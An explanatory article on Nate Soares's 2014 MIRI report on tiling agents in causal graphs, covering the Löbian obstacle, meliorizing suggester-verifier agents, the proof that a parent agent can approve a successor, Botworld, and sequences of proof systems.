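# Nate Soares's "Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs"

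## The problem of trusting a successor, and the 2013 paper that posed it

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014) is an eight-page technical report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked at the time on mathematical questions about the safety of future AI. The report is dated May 2014, but MIRI released it on 16 December 2014, with a short notice on its website, *New report*. Soares proves that an agent that acts only on proofs can approve building another agent much like itself inside a network of causes and effects, provided it can prove certain facts about the network and the new agent. MIRI's researchers call such approval "tiling" because a design that approves agents like itself can repeat without end, like tiles across a floor.

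The problem came from an earlier and much longer paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Marcello Herreshoff and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put a draft online by early June 2013. In the post that released it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that they had refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. Soares took his proof from a shorter text he had written with his colleague Fallenstein, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), and most of his vocabulary goes back to the 2013 paper.

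### Self-modification as construction

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated a program that edits its own code and a program that writes a second program as the same case. Either way, some machine will run the new code and act on it, and it makes little difference to the consequences whether that machine is the one that ran the old agent or a different one. The agent that exists after the change is the successor, and the agent that made the change is its parent. An agent that leaves its code unchanged has chosen a successor identical to itself.

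They also had a practical reason to use a single rule for all of the agent's actions, which was to close a loophole. If the designers wrote one set of rules for changes inside the agent and another for its actions in the outside world, an agent that may not make a certain change to itself could build an external device that makes the change for it.

A parent could decide whether to approve a successor by running it on a set of test problems and keeping it if the average score went up, much as an evolutionary algorithm does. In his post, Yudkowsky objected that testing leaves some chance of disaster at every rewrite, and that these chances add up. If each rewrite carries an independent one percent risk of a fatal error, an agent that rewrites itself a hundred times has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding one. Proofs avoid this accumulation of risk because, if the axioms are true, the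 conclusion is as true at the hundredth rewrite as at the first. He added that the early rewrites would happen on a computer chip, which is about as close to deterministic as an engineered environment gets, though he did not think that a realistic AI would resemble the agents in the paper.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that a parent must be able to trust its successor without predicting the successor's exact actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the parent could foresee every move, it could make those moves itself, which would defeat the purpose of building a better agent. Similarly, the programmers of a chess computer cannot say which move it will play, but they know from its design that it will try to win. In the 2013 formalism, the principle restricts what the parent may use in its proofs. The parent may prove that every action the successor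 takes has a certain property, but it may not rely on knowing which action the successor will take. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) kept the principle in *Understanding Trust*, a recent attempt at tiling results, and described the trust it calls for as resting on "more abstract reasoning about the properties of the trustee".

### From "provable" to "true"

The basic scheme has a parent, a successor and a goal G. Both agents check proofs in the same proof system T, a fixed stock of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The successor follows one rule: it performs an action b only after finding a proof in T that if it performs b, then G comes about. (The paper also lets an agent act on a proof that nothing of importance will happen. That allowance has no bearing on the difficulty.)

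The parent follows the same rule, and building the successor is one of its actions. So it needs a proof in T that building the successor leads to G. It can read the successor's code and see that the motors move only after the proof checker has accepted a proof. From the code alone, then, it can prove this:

(1) For every action b, if the successor performs b, then T proves "if the successor performs b, then G".

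What it needs is this:

(2) For every action b, if the successor performs b, then G.

The two differ only by the words "T proves". A human reader who is confident that T proves only truths can drop those words. The parent can drop them only if T itself proves, for each relevant statement φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The set of these statements for every φ is called the soundness schema. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", which shortens the schema to □φ → φ.

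A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It holds for any system T that includes ordinary arithmetic and for any statement φ:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself, and in that case the assurance adds nothing. The derivation is short and uses a self-referring sentence. Kurt Gödel's technique lets one construct a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L is true exactly when the statement "if L is provable, then φ is true" holds.

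1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent statement □L → φ. It proves □L as well, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce. Putting the two together, T proves φ. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Chained to the result of step 1, this gives a proof in T of □L → φ.
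3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and from □L and □L → φ it proves φ.

This reasoning applies to any sentence φ, including "0 = 1". A system able to prove its whole soundness schema would therefore prove 0 = 1, and with it every other sentence. An agent using such a system could find a "proof" in favour of any action.

Restricting the schema to the instances the parent needs, those in which φ is "if the successor performs b, then G", does not solve the problem. Löb's theorem applies to each instance separately, so the parent can prove one in T only if T already proves that particular φ. The parent would have to establish for itself, for each action b, that b leads to G or that the successor will not do b. The successor's own search for proofs would then contribute nothing, and the parent would have to do the detailed forecasting that the Vingean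 principle was meant to avoid.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It explains why Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, appears so often in MIRI's papers. Patrick LaVictoire took up this question in an introduction that MIRI made public in *New report* (2015). His short answer was that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises whenever an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

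T cannot establish its own soundness, but a stronger system can. Take ordinary arithmetic as T₀, and make T₁ by adding as new axioms all the statements "if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true". A parent that uses T₁ can go from (1) to (2) for a successor that uses T₀. T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, but the tenth successor uses T₀ and can approve nobody by this argument. Logicians can define a system that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest, but a parent that uses it must still pick one particular Tₙ for its successor, and the sequence then reaches T₀ after n more steps. Longer infinite sequences have the same problem, since any descending series of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) stops after finitely many steps.

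The descent also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a standard example from logic, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every strategy eventually wins. Ordinary arithmetic proves this for hydras of any one given height, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. T₁ does, provided its new axioms also cover formulas about an arbitrary number. An agent that hands T₀ to its successor has therefore built a weaker reasoner than itself, even though the aim was self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the descent, but each has awkward side effects.

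### What the 2013 paper left to improve

All of this concerns a goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent usually aims to maximize expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of a number U that measures how good each outcome is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism in this direction, but in their abstract they called the result "a very crude extension", and they left open what decision rule a self-modifying agent should use under uncertainty.

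One problem came from how they had split the agent into two parts, a design that had looked attractive in a purely logical setting. An untrusted part searches for actions and proofs by any method, and a trusted part checks each proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. MIRI later called this the suggester-verifier architecture. The suggester can be arbitrarily clever and opaque, because the agent acts only on proofs the verifier has accepted. That is enough in deductive logic, which is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate an old proof. If the suggester leaves something out, the worst that can happen is that a good proof never arrives and the agent does nothing.

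Probabilities are not monotonic, and the paper's example of a bet shows why this is a problem. Suppose an agent may act whenever it can prove that the expected payoff is at least $20. Someone offers it a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The expected payoff is $30, so the bet passes. Now suppose the coin has already landed tails and the suggester has this information. The bet is now worth only $10, so the agent should decline. But the suggester can leave out the result and submit the original calculation. Every line of it is correct, so the verifier finds no error and the agent takes the bet. A parent therefore can't rely on the verifier to keep its successor above $20, because omitting a premise can do as much damage as including a false one.

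Yudkowsky counted even this failure as progress. In a discussion under his post, he argued that a researcher who can state exactly why the split between suggester and verifier doesn't work for expected utility is further along than one who has no formalism.

The paper's remedy was to require the successor to observe every chance variable before it acts. The suggester then has no unobserved information to conceal, and the parent's proof goes through again. But the resulting causal model can't represent ordinary evidence, because a chance variable has no probability until it is observed. Assigning one earlier could cause a contradiction. If the agent began with the statement that some variable equals 0.7, as a prior probability, and a sensor later supplied the value 1, its proof system would contain both statements and could derive 0.7 = 1. Most evidence is also less decisive than that sensor.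 A falling barometer makes a storm more likely without settling whether one will come, so an agent needs one probability before the reading and a different one after it. If the agent can only add statements, never remove them, it can't represent that change unless it labels each probability with the evidence behind it.

It was also unclear what the agent should try to prove about expected utility. The rule in the coin example is satisficing, which accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought this far too permissive. With a threshold of 2 × 10¹⁵, an agent that discovers an action certain to yield 10¹⁶ may take it, but may equally well choose a lottery with a 30 percent chance of gaining 10¹⁶, a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 10 percent chance of destroying 10¹⁶. The lottery's expected utility is 0.3 × 10¹⁶ minus 0.1 × 10¹⁶,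 which is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the rule allows it.

Maximizing would exclude it, because a maximizing agent must take the best action available. To prove that an action is the best, an agent has to compare it with every alternative, including those it has had no time to think of, and no agent can do this outside trivial problems. An agent could reasonably try to maximize expected utility in the time it has, as a poker player maximizes expected winnings without seeing the other hands, but this requires probabilities for the results of calculations the agent has not carried out, which an agent built around proofs does not have.

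What the paper called meliorizing, from the Latin for "better", falls between the two. A meliorizing agent starts with a default plan and gives it up only for one that it can show to be an improvement. The model was the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had doubts about this rule as well, which they illustrated with an agent meant to save humanity from an asteroid. Its default is to do nothing. The first alternative it happens to examine would save a thousand people and then shut the agent down. The agent switches to this plan because it is better than doing nothing, and billions of people die whom it might have saved by searching longer. Each switch is an improvement, but the rule does not specify how long to search or which improvements to reject.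 Soares still adopted meliorizing agents in 2014. Their rule at least requires a comparison that a proof can settle, between one proposed action and one fallback.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Soares also used causal graphs, a standard tool, to describe the world in which such comparisons take place. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a rule for each variable that determines its value, or the probabilities of its values, from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the biologist Sewall Wright's statistical work in the 1920s and counts a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl among its most influential modern statements.

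The next example, which the philosopher James Woodward (2007) also uses, returns to the barometer. Air pressure has arrows to the barometer's reading and to the occurrence of a storm, but no arrow runs between the reading and the storm. Suppose the pressure is low on one day in five, storms follow on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of other days, and the barometer is always accurate. Someone who sees a low reading can infer low pressure and should put the chance of a storm at 80 percent. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down to "low" learns nothing about the air pressure, so for them the chance of a storm stays at 24 percent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1).

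Pearl's notation distinguishes the two situations. An observed low reading is "reading = low", and a reading forced from outside is do(reading := low). To compute the effect of an intervention, one replaces the variable's usual rule with the chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger writes that, on the graph, the do-operator "breaks all of (and only) the causal arrows going into" the variable. After the intervention, the needle no longer depends on the pressure, but the storm still does.

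An agent that weighs its own options needs both operations. It should update its probabilities on what it observes, but treat its own action as an intervention. If it treated the action as evidence, it could make the same mistake as a person who pushes the needle down and then expects rain. The expression E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] combines the two operations, giving the expected utility when the agent has observed o and sets its action A to a. Soares writes the statement that his agent must prove in this form, with the observation as an explicit condition. If the agent has seen the coin land tails, the verifier rejects a calculation that treats the outcome as unknown, because it doesn't prove the required statement. This protection doesn't cover information that the suggester has from anywhere other than O.

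## How an agent in a causal graph can approve a successor

In Soares's report, an agent is one variable, or node, in a causal graph. Arrows run into this node, A, from whatever the agent observes and out to whatever it affects. A single observation node O is enough, since several observations can always be combined into one. O takes one of finitely many values, the agent has finitely many actions, and a function π assigns an action to each observation.

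Even a thermostat meets this definition, as does a node that gives the same output for every input. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* later proposed a stricter causal definition, in which an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Soares does not need such a test because he goes on to specify how his agent's function works internally.

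An agent A can build a successor if it affects a node A′ that has its own observation O′ and finite set of actions, and if some of A's actions make A′ behave according to a particular function π′. For example, if A is a robot's control program today and A′ is the robot's behaviour tomorrow, writing new code to the robot's disk is such an action. Many choices of π′ would do harm, and only some of the harmless ones are provably harmless, so Soares does not want A to approve every π′. He looks for functions that A can prove safe and that also resemble A.

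### The target theorem

The parent is a meliorizing suggester-verifier agent with a utility function U, a proof system T and a fallback policy f, which fixes a default action f(o) for every observation o. To perform some other action a, it needs a valid proof in T of a statement called the target theorem (the numbers from here on are Soares's own):

(1) E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

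The two sides differ only in what the agent does.

Soares's wording differs slightly from his formula. In words, he requires a proof that a yields "more expected utility" than the fallback, but the formula uses ≥, so a only has to yield at least as much. The term "target theorem" comes from the Gödel machine, and Schmidhuber (2003) gave both versions in *Gödel Machines*. His main version uses a strict ">", while a relaxed alternative lets the machine rewrite itself once it has proved that the change won't make things worse. Soares's proof needs the relaxed version to cover a successor whose fallback is exactly as good as the parent's. To prove that such a successor is strictly better, the parent would have to show that the successor will sometimes find an improvement, which requires predicting what it will find.

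The two designs also differ in their fallback. A Gödel machine compares a rewrite with keeping its current program, which would go on searching for other rewrites. A proof that it should switch now therefore covers everything it might have found later, so Schmidhuber could call each accepted rewrite globally optimal. Soares's fallback can be any fixed policy, even "do nothing", and a proof of (1) shows only that a is no worse than that policy. This leaves the asteroid problem from the 2013 paper unsolved. But Fallenstein and Soares argued that Schmidhuber's choice of fallback makes target theorems very hard to prove. The machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, and an inconsistent machine could accept a "proof" in favour of any policy, including the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that keeping its current program would turn out better than any rewrite on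 offer.

### Four conditions

Almost every quantity in the argument assumes that the parent has seen o and done a. Soares shortens E[… | O = o, do(A := a), …] to Eₒₐ[… | …], and writes Pₒₐ for probabilities under the same assumption. Suppose a is meant to install π′ at A′, and π′ has its own proof system T′ and fallback policy f′. The parent can prove (1) in T if it can prove four other statements in T. It isn't enough for them to be true, because the verifier accepts only proofs.

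The first of them describes how the successor works:

(2) For every observation o′ and action a′, if π′(o′) = a′, then either a′ = f′(o′), or T′ proves "Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := f′(o′))]".

The successor departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that the departure does no harm. If the successor uses the parent's architecture, the parent can establish this by reading the successor's code. The successor can also use a different architecture, as long as (2) is still provable.

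(3) Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := f′(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

This condition compares the two fallback policies. On the left, the parent builds the successor, but an intervention then makes A′ follow f′, whatever the successor's program would have chosen. The parent has to prove that this would be at least as good as performing its own fallback action. The intervention is hypothetical, and the comparison only gives the parent a lower bound to reason from.

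(4) For every formula φ(n) about a number n, and for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true.

This is the soundness schema, in the form that covers formulas about an arbitrary number. If T′ is the same system as T, then by Löb's theorem T cannot prove the schema unless T is inconsistent.

(5) Pₒₐ[A′ = π′(O′)] = 1

With probability 1, the node A′ does what π′ prescribes, so the installation cannot fail. Soares relaxes this condition in a second proof.

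### The proof

The parent wants to know Eₒₐ[U], the expected utility of building the successor, which is the left side of the target theorem. By condition (5), A′ is certain to follow π′ anyway, so an intervention that makes it follow π′ changes nothing:

(6) Eₒₐ[U] = Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))]

The right side is an average over everything the successor might observe. It equals the sum, over each o′, of Pₒₐ[O′ = o′] times Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))]. The intervention at A′ doesn't change the probabilities Pₒₐ[O′ = o′], because the successor observes before it acts.

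The parent can't calculate these terms, since it doesn't know which action π′(o′) will turn out to be. It can, however, compare each term with what the successor's fallback would achieve after the same observation. In step (7) Soares writes φ(o′, a′) for the inequality in quotation marks in condition (2), which is the successor's own target theorem. There are finitely many pairs of an observation and an action, so one can number them, and φ becomes a formula about a number. Condition (4) then applies to it:

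(8) For every o′ and a′, if T′ proves φ(o′, a′), then φ(o′, a′) is true.

Next, take any observation o′. By condition (2), the successor either performs its fallback action or has a proof in T′ of φ(o′, π′(o′)). If it performs the fallback action, the two expected utilities are the same number. If it has a proof, then by (8) the inequality it has proved is true. So for every o′:

(9) Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))] ≥ Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := f′(o′))]

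The parent gets this far without knowing, for any particular observation, whether the successor will use its fallback or find a proof, which is how the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. Soares's prose is less precise than his formulas here. He writes that for each o′, either T proves that the successor uses its fallback, or T proves that T′ has the required proof. Read literally, this means the parent must prove in advance which alternative holds for each o′. Condition (2) requires only a proof of the whole "either … or" statement, and the derivation uses nothing more.

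The rest is arithmetic. If one quantity is at least as large as another for every observation, its average is at least as large too. Step (10) states this for the two sums, and step (11) turns the sums back into expectations:

(11) Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] ≥ Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := f′(O′))]

By condition (3), the right side of (11) is at least as large as the value of the parent's own fallback, which gives:

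(12) Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

By (6), the left side equals Eₒₐ[U], so (12) is the target theorem. The verifier accepts the proof and the parent builds its successor.

### What a copy has to remember

The subscripts in condition (2) mean that the successor has to reason about E[U | O = o, do(A := a), O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)], written here without the abbreviation. Its theorem has to account for what the parent saw and did, as well as what the successor itself sees and does.

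The coin bet from the 2013 paper shows how the argument can fail when the successor lacks information the parent has. Suppose the parent has seen the coin land tails and is considering a successor whose fallback is to decline the bet and keep $20. If the successor has no record of the toss, it can prove that the bet is worth $30 on average, and accept. For the parent, which knows the result, the bet is worth $10. The successor's proof is valid and its proof system may be sound, but it has proved a different theorem from the one in (2). The parent therefore can't establish (2) for this successor, and the argument stops before step (9).

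An exact copy of the parent fails in the same way, and for another reason. The parent's verifier checks theorems about the nodes O and A. If the parent installed the same code unchanged at A′, the copy would still check proofs about what A should do, although A has already acted. The parent must redirect the copy to O′ and A′ and write o and a into the theorem that its verifier checks. This is hard to see in Soares's notation. He describes a successor that receives the same utility function U as the parent, along with a proof system, a suggester and a fallback policy, and says that (2) is then provable by inspection. That holds only if the successor's code also contains o and a.

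The record gets longer with each generation. When the successor builds its own successor, it needs the same kind of proof, so the new agent's theorem must include two earlier observations and two earlier actions. The hundredth successor's theorem must include a hundred of each, unless the agents can prove that a shorter record contains everything relevant. When an agent tiles in Soares's sense, its successor is a copy with an updated memory and, because of Löb's theorem, generally a different proof system.

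### An example with numbers

Suppose the parent has a fallback worth 4 and is considering building a successor that will observe rain with probability 0.3 or sun with probability 0.7. The successor's fallback is worth 5 in either case. If the successor observes rain, its suggester will find nothing better. If it observes sun, the suggester will find an action worth 8, with a proof that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The true expected utility of building the successor is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1.

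By step (9), the parent can prove that the outcome is worth at least 5 after rain and at least 5 after sun. The average is therefore at least 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5. Since 5 is more than 4, the parent has proved its target theorem and may go ahead. It can't arrive at 7.1 without knowing what the successor's suggester will find.

Condition (3) concerns only the average, so the successor's fallback may be worse than the parent's after some observations. A fallback worth 3 after rain and 6 after sun would average 5.1 and also satisfy the condition.

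The parent can't use this argument to approve a successor whose only advantage is that it thinks better if building it uses up any resources. Suppose both agents have the same fallback, doing nothing, which is worth 4 if the parent never builds anything. Building the successor uses up resources worth 0.1, so the successor's fallback is worth only 3.9. If the action the successor will find after sun is still worth 8, the successor is worth 0.3 × 3.9 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.77, far more than 4. But the parent can prove only that the successor is worth at least 3.9, so condition (3) fails.

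The proof also doesn't depend on how good the suggester is. If the suggester in the original example is replaced with a broken one that never finds anything, the true value drops from 7.1 to 5, but the parent's proof doesn't change. Fallenstein and Soares accepted this, and explained it with a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback policy and the verifier are meant to prevent destruction, while the benefit has to come from the suggester, which the designers choose in the hope that it will do well.

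### How the proof developed

Soares's report lists three references: his paper with Fallenstein, a paper by Schmidhuber on Gödel machines, and a report on Botworld, a simulated world that he uses as an example. It does not list the 2013 tiling paper, but draws on it indirectly, through the paper with Fallenstein, which cites it for the Löbian obstacle and the descending sequence of proof systems. The paper with Fallenstein dates from the same month as the report. MIRI released it as a working paper in *New paper* (2014), a notice of 6 May, and added in an update of 14 May that AGI-14, a conference on artificial general intelligence, had accepted it.

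Fallenstein and Soares started from a model by the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In older models such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent exchanges observations and actions with an environment that it isn't part of, and it assumes its future self will keep maximizing expected utility. Orseau and Ring made the agent part of the environment. At each moment the agent has a policy, and the environment determines the probability of each policy it might have next. Such an agent can't assume that its future self will maximize expected utility, so it has to work out how its later policy will behave.

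Fallenstein and Soares reduced this to a single decision. The agent makes one observation o and takes one action a, which includes the state the agent leaves itself in. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of each choice and encodes nearly everything the agent knows about the world. The agent needs only a definition of this function in the language of set theory, which it uses in proofs, and never has to compute the function itself.

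They then assumed that this function splits up according to what happens next. With probability P′(o′) the agent observes o′, follows its new policy π′, and gets an expected utility of EU′(o′, π′(o′)). With probability P′(∗) the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that observing and acting no longer describe what the agent does, and the expected utility is then EU′∗. The parent must be able to prove the resulting equation:

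EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′∗ + the sum over all o′ of P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The parent must also prove that this total would be at least EU(o, f(o)) if f′ replaced π′, and it needs the soundness schema for T′. The rest of the proof follows Soares's report. The parent reads the successor's code, applies the schema and compares the sums. Fallenstein and Soares were more explicit about memory, because their successor receives the new function EU′ instead of EU.

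The main change from the 2013 paper was in what the parent has to prove. That paper's basic scheme required each of the successor's actions to lead to a goal G. Now the successor only has to do at least as well in expectation as a fallback policy, without guaranteeing any result. It also doesn't have to observe every chance variable before it acts, as the 2013 remedy for the coin bet required, because expected utility can average over the ones it hasn't observed. A comment under *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a May 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, placed meliorizers second in the series of agents that provably tile, after satisficers. The commenter expected that researchers would eventually want something between a meliorizer and a maximizer.

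Soares's own contribution was to define EU, EU′ and P′. Fallenstein and Soares had assumed that these functions exist and satisfy the equation. In a causal graph, EU(o, a) is E[U | O = o, do(A := a)], and the other quantities have similar definitions. When installation is certain, the breakdown term disappears and the equation follows from condition (5) and the ordinary rules of probability, so the parent has to prove one fact about the graph instead of an equation between unexplained functions. Soares announces this simplification in his opening paragraph.

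He adds that, under his definitions, the more general proof for uncertain installation is "precisely the same" as the earlier one. This needs a small correction, because in the earlier paper P′(∗) and the probabilities P′(o′) together add up to 1. Soares defines P′(o′) on the assumption that installation has succeeded, so his values of P′(o′) add up to 1 without P′(∗). Multiplying each P′(o′) by the probability of success makes the definitions match, and the proof already includes that factor.

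## Whether the proof's conditions can be met

A parent can usually establish condition (2) by reading the successor's code. Conditions (3) and (5) depend on the world the two agents act in, and condition (4) depends on the proof systems they use.

### When installation can fail

Condition (5) requires that the parent's action is certain to make A′ follow π′. Soares thought this unrealistic and mentioned cosmic rays, unexpected failures and rival agents that also want to control A′. His second proof drops (5) and replaces (3) with a condition that allows for failure:

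(13) Pₒₐ[A′ ≠ π′(O′)] × Eₒₐ[U | A′ ≠ π′(O′)] + Pₒₐ[A′ = π′(O′)] × Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := f′(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

The first product, which Soares calls E∗, is what failed installations contribute to expected utility. The second is what successful installations contribute, assuming, as in (3), that the successor then follows its fallback policy. The parent must prove that the total is at least the value of its own fallback action.

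The second proof begins by splitting the value of building the successor into the same two cases:

(14) Eₒₐ[U] = E∗ + Pₒₐ[A′ = π′(O′)] × Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))]

Soares then reuses the first proof. By (2) and (4), the last factor is at least as large as it would be if the successor followed f′. The target theorem then follows from (13).

In the earlier example, the parent's fallback was worth 4, the successor's fallback 5, and the successor itself 7.1. Suppose installation fails with probability p, independently of everything else, and a failure is worth 0. Condition (13) becomes 5 × (1 − p) ≥ 4, so the parent approves only if p is at most 0.2. At p = 0.25, it can prove a value of only 3.75 and refuses, although building the successor is worth 0.75 × 7.1 = 5.325. If a failure is instead worth −100, the parent refuses unless p is below about one percent.

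Step (14) fails in some graphs. Splitting an expectation into two cases requires the expected utility given that installation succeeded, Eₒₐ[U | A′ = π′(O′)]. Soares instead uses the expected utility when an intervention makes A′ follow π′. The two can differ if something that affects the installation also affects utility by another route.

Soares doesn't discuss such a case, but a small example shows the error. A solar flare occurs with probability 0.5. If it occurs, the installation fails and utility is 10. Otherwise, the installation succeeds and utility is 0, whatever the successor does. Building the successor is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. In (14), E∗ is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The intervention at A′ doesn't affect the flare, which still occurs half the time and yields a utility of 10, so the last factor is also 5. The formula gives 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 because it counts half of the flare's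 benefit a second time.

The left side of (13) is also 7.5, since the successor's behaviour makes no difference. If the parent's fallback is worth 6, then (13) holds, and a parent that relied on (13) would give up 6 to get 5. A parent that checks the whole proof is safe, because (14) is false in this graph and a sound proof system can't prove it. But then Soares's second theorem, that (2), (4) and (13) are enough to prove the target theorem, is wrong as stated.

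Soares already gives the repair when he compares his proof with the one he wrote with Fallenstein. There he defines the successor's expected utility as Eₒₐ[U | A′ = π′(O′), O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)], which also conditions on successful installation. In the example, success means that there was no flare, so this quantity is 0 and the total is 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is correct. With the same change to (13), the parent keeps its fallback.

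In the definition, the condition "A′ = π′(O′)" contradicts do(A′ := a′) whenever π′ prescribes an action other than a′. One can avoid this by adding a node, with an arrow to A′, that records whether the installation succeeded, and conditioning on that node instead. The successor's target theorem must then include the fact that its installation succeeded, along with the parent's observation and action.

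### Botworld

Soares names one world, MIRI's *Botworld*, in which he thinks a parent can prove what it needs. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change step by step according to fixed rules, made for studying self-modifying agents that are part of their environment. Soares and Fallenstein designed it to make awkward situations concrete. *Exploring Botworld* gives two examples, an agent whose source code others can read and an agent that spreads itself over several machines. According to the post, they had no plans to make Botworld "more than an explanatory tool".

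Botworld's rules take up a few hundred lines of code, which Soares (2014) posted as *Illiterate Botworld*. A robot has a frame, a processor, some memory registers and an inventory. At each step it can move, lift or drop an item, inspect or destroy another robot, build a new one, or pass. To build a robot, it needs a frame, a processor and any registers the new robot will have, all lying in its square. It also chooses what the new robot's memory will contain, so it writes its successor's program. After the commands take effect, each processor runs for a fixed number of instructions. A player's score is the total value of the items that robots on the player's home square are carrying.

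Soares turns this into a causal graph by giving every square one node per time step and another for its state halfway through the step, after the commands but before the computation. For each processor, there is also a node for every square and time step. Its value is the robot with that processor if the robot is in that square at that time, and "null" otherwise. Further nodes hold the robot's input and its state after each instruction. The arrows follow the rules of the game and always point forward in time. If A is a robot now, A′ can be the robot with the same processor one step later, in the same square or a neighbouring one, which covers self-modification. A′ can also be a new robot that A has just built from a different processor.

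Soares lists all these nodes and arrows but does not prove that the conditions hold. He writes that an agent with enough knowledge of the rules can show (5), and that the graph's structure lends itself to proving (3), but he specifies no robot, utility function or fallback policy with which to check either claim. He also includes (4) among the statements an agent can prove in Botworld, although (4) concerns only the two proof systems, not the graph.

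The source code shows that an agent can't prove (5) from the rules alone. A build fails if another robot in the square tries to take or use one of the parts in the same step. An attacker can also destroy a robot that stays where it is and carries too few shields. A robot's input lists the other robots' frames and inventories but not their programs, so the robot generally can't prove what they will do next.

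A robot that is alone in its square, with suitable parts and enough memory for the new program, can prove (5). Robots arriving from other squares use that step to move, so they can't interfere. Condition (3) is also easy to meet when no other robots are in the game and the fallback for both parent and successor is to pass until the end. Parts on the ground don't count towards the score, and a new robot that only passes adds nothing to it, so both sides of (3) are equal.

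In a crowded square, the parent has to use (13) and assign probabilities to the other robots' actions. The error in (14) matters here because a rival that takes the parts may also take valuable cargo, affecting both the installation and the score.

### When both agents use the same proof system

Soares's proof uses condition (4) for only one formula, the successor's target theorem. If the successor had the same proof system T as the parent, then by Löb's theorem T could meet the condition for that formula only by proving the target theorem for every observation and every action. That means proving that no action is ever worse than the successor's fallback. Fallenstein and Soares noted that this makes the fallback "the worst of all possible policies".

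In the example, the successor's fallback after rain is worth 5. If the successor could also wreck itself, an outcome worth 0, T would prove that 0 ≥ 5. If the fallback were the worst policy, there would be no contradiction, but the parent could then approve any successor, with or without a verifier.

Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that one can write down a system that contains ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) and asserts its own soundness schema, but that such a system is inconsistent. If both agents use plain ZFC, the parent has to refuse even an obviously safe rewrite.

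Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty. It starts with axioms about its hardware, environment, utility function and own program. The difficulty arises when it considers switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms and a faster proof search. To show that the new machine will make only good changes, the old one must trust proofs in its own system, which Löb's theorem rules out. Some rewrites avoid this, such as a switch to a fixed program whose behaviour the machine can analyse directly. It could also switch to a machine with a weaker proof system, but Fallenstein and Soares considered this undesirable.

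### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way to satisfy (4) is to use the descending sequence from the 2013 paper, in which each system proves the soundness of the next, weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares took ZFC as T₀ and gave the parent T₇, which allows seven rewrites. The designers can choose a higher number, but they have to choose it in advance. In Botworld, where the same robot one step later counts as a successor, seven rewrites may last only seven steps.

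Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence in which every system proves the soundness of the next. The systems are consistent, but they prove some false statements. A workshop in December 2013 produced a better sequence, one of the results in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described the construction, which was joint work with Christiano. System Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic and one additional axiom:

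If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

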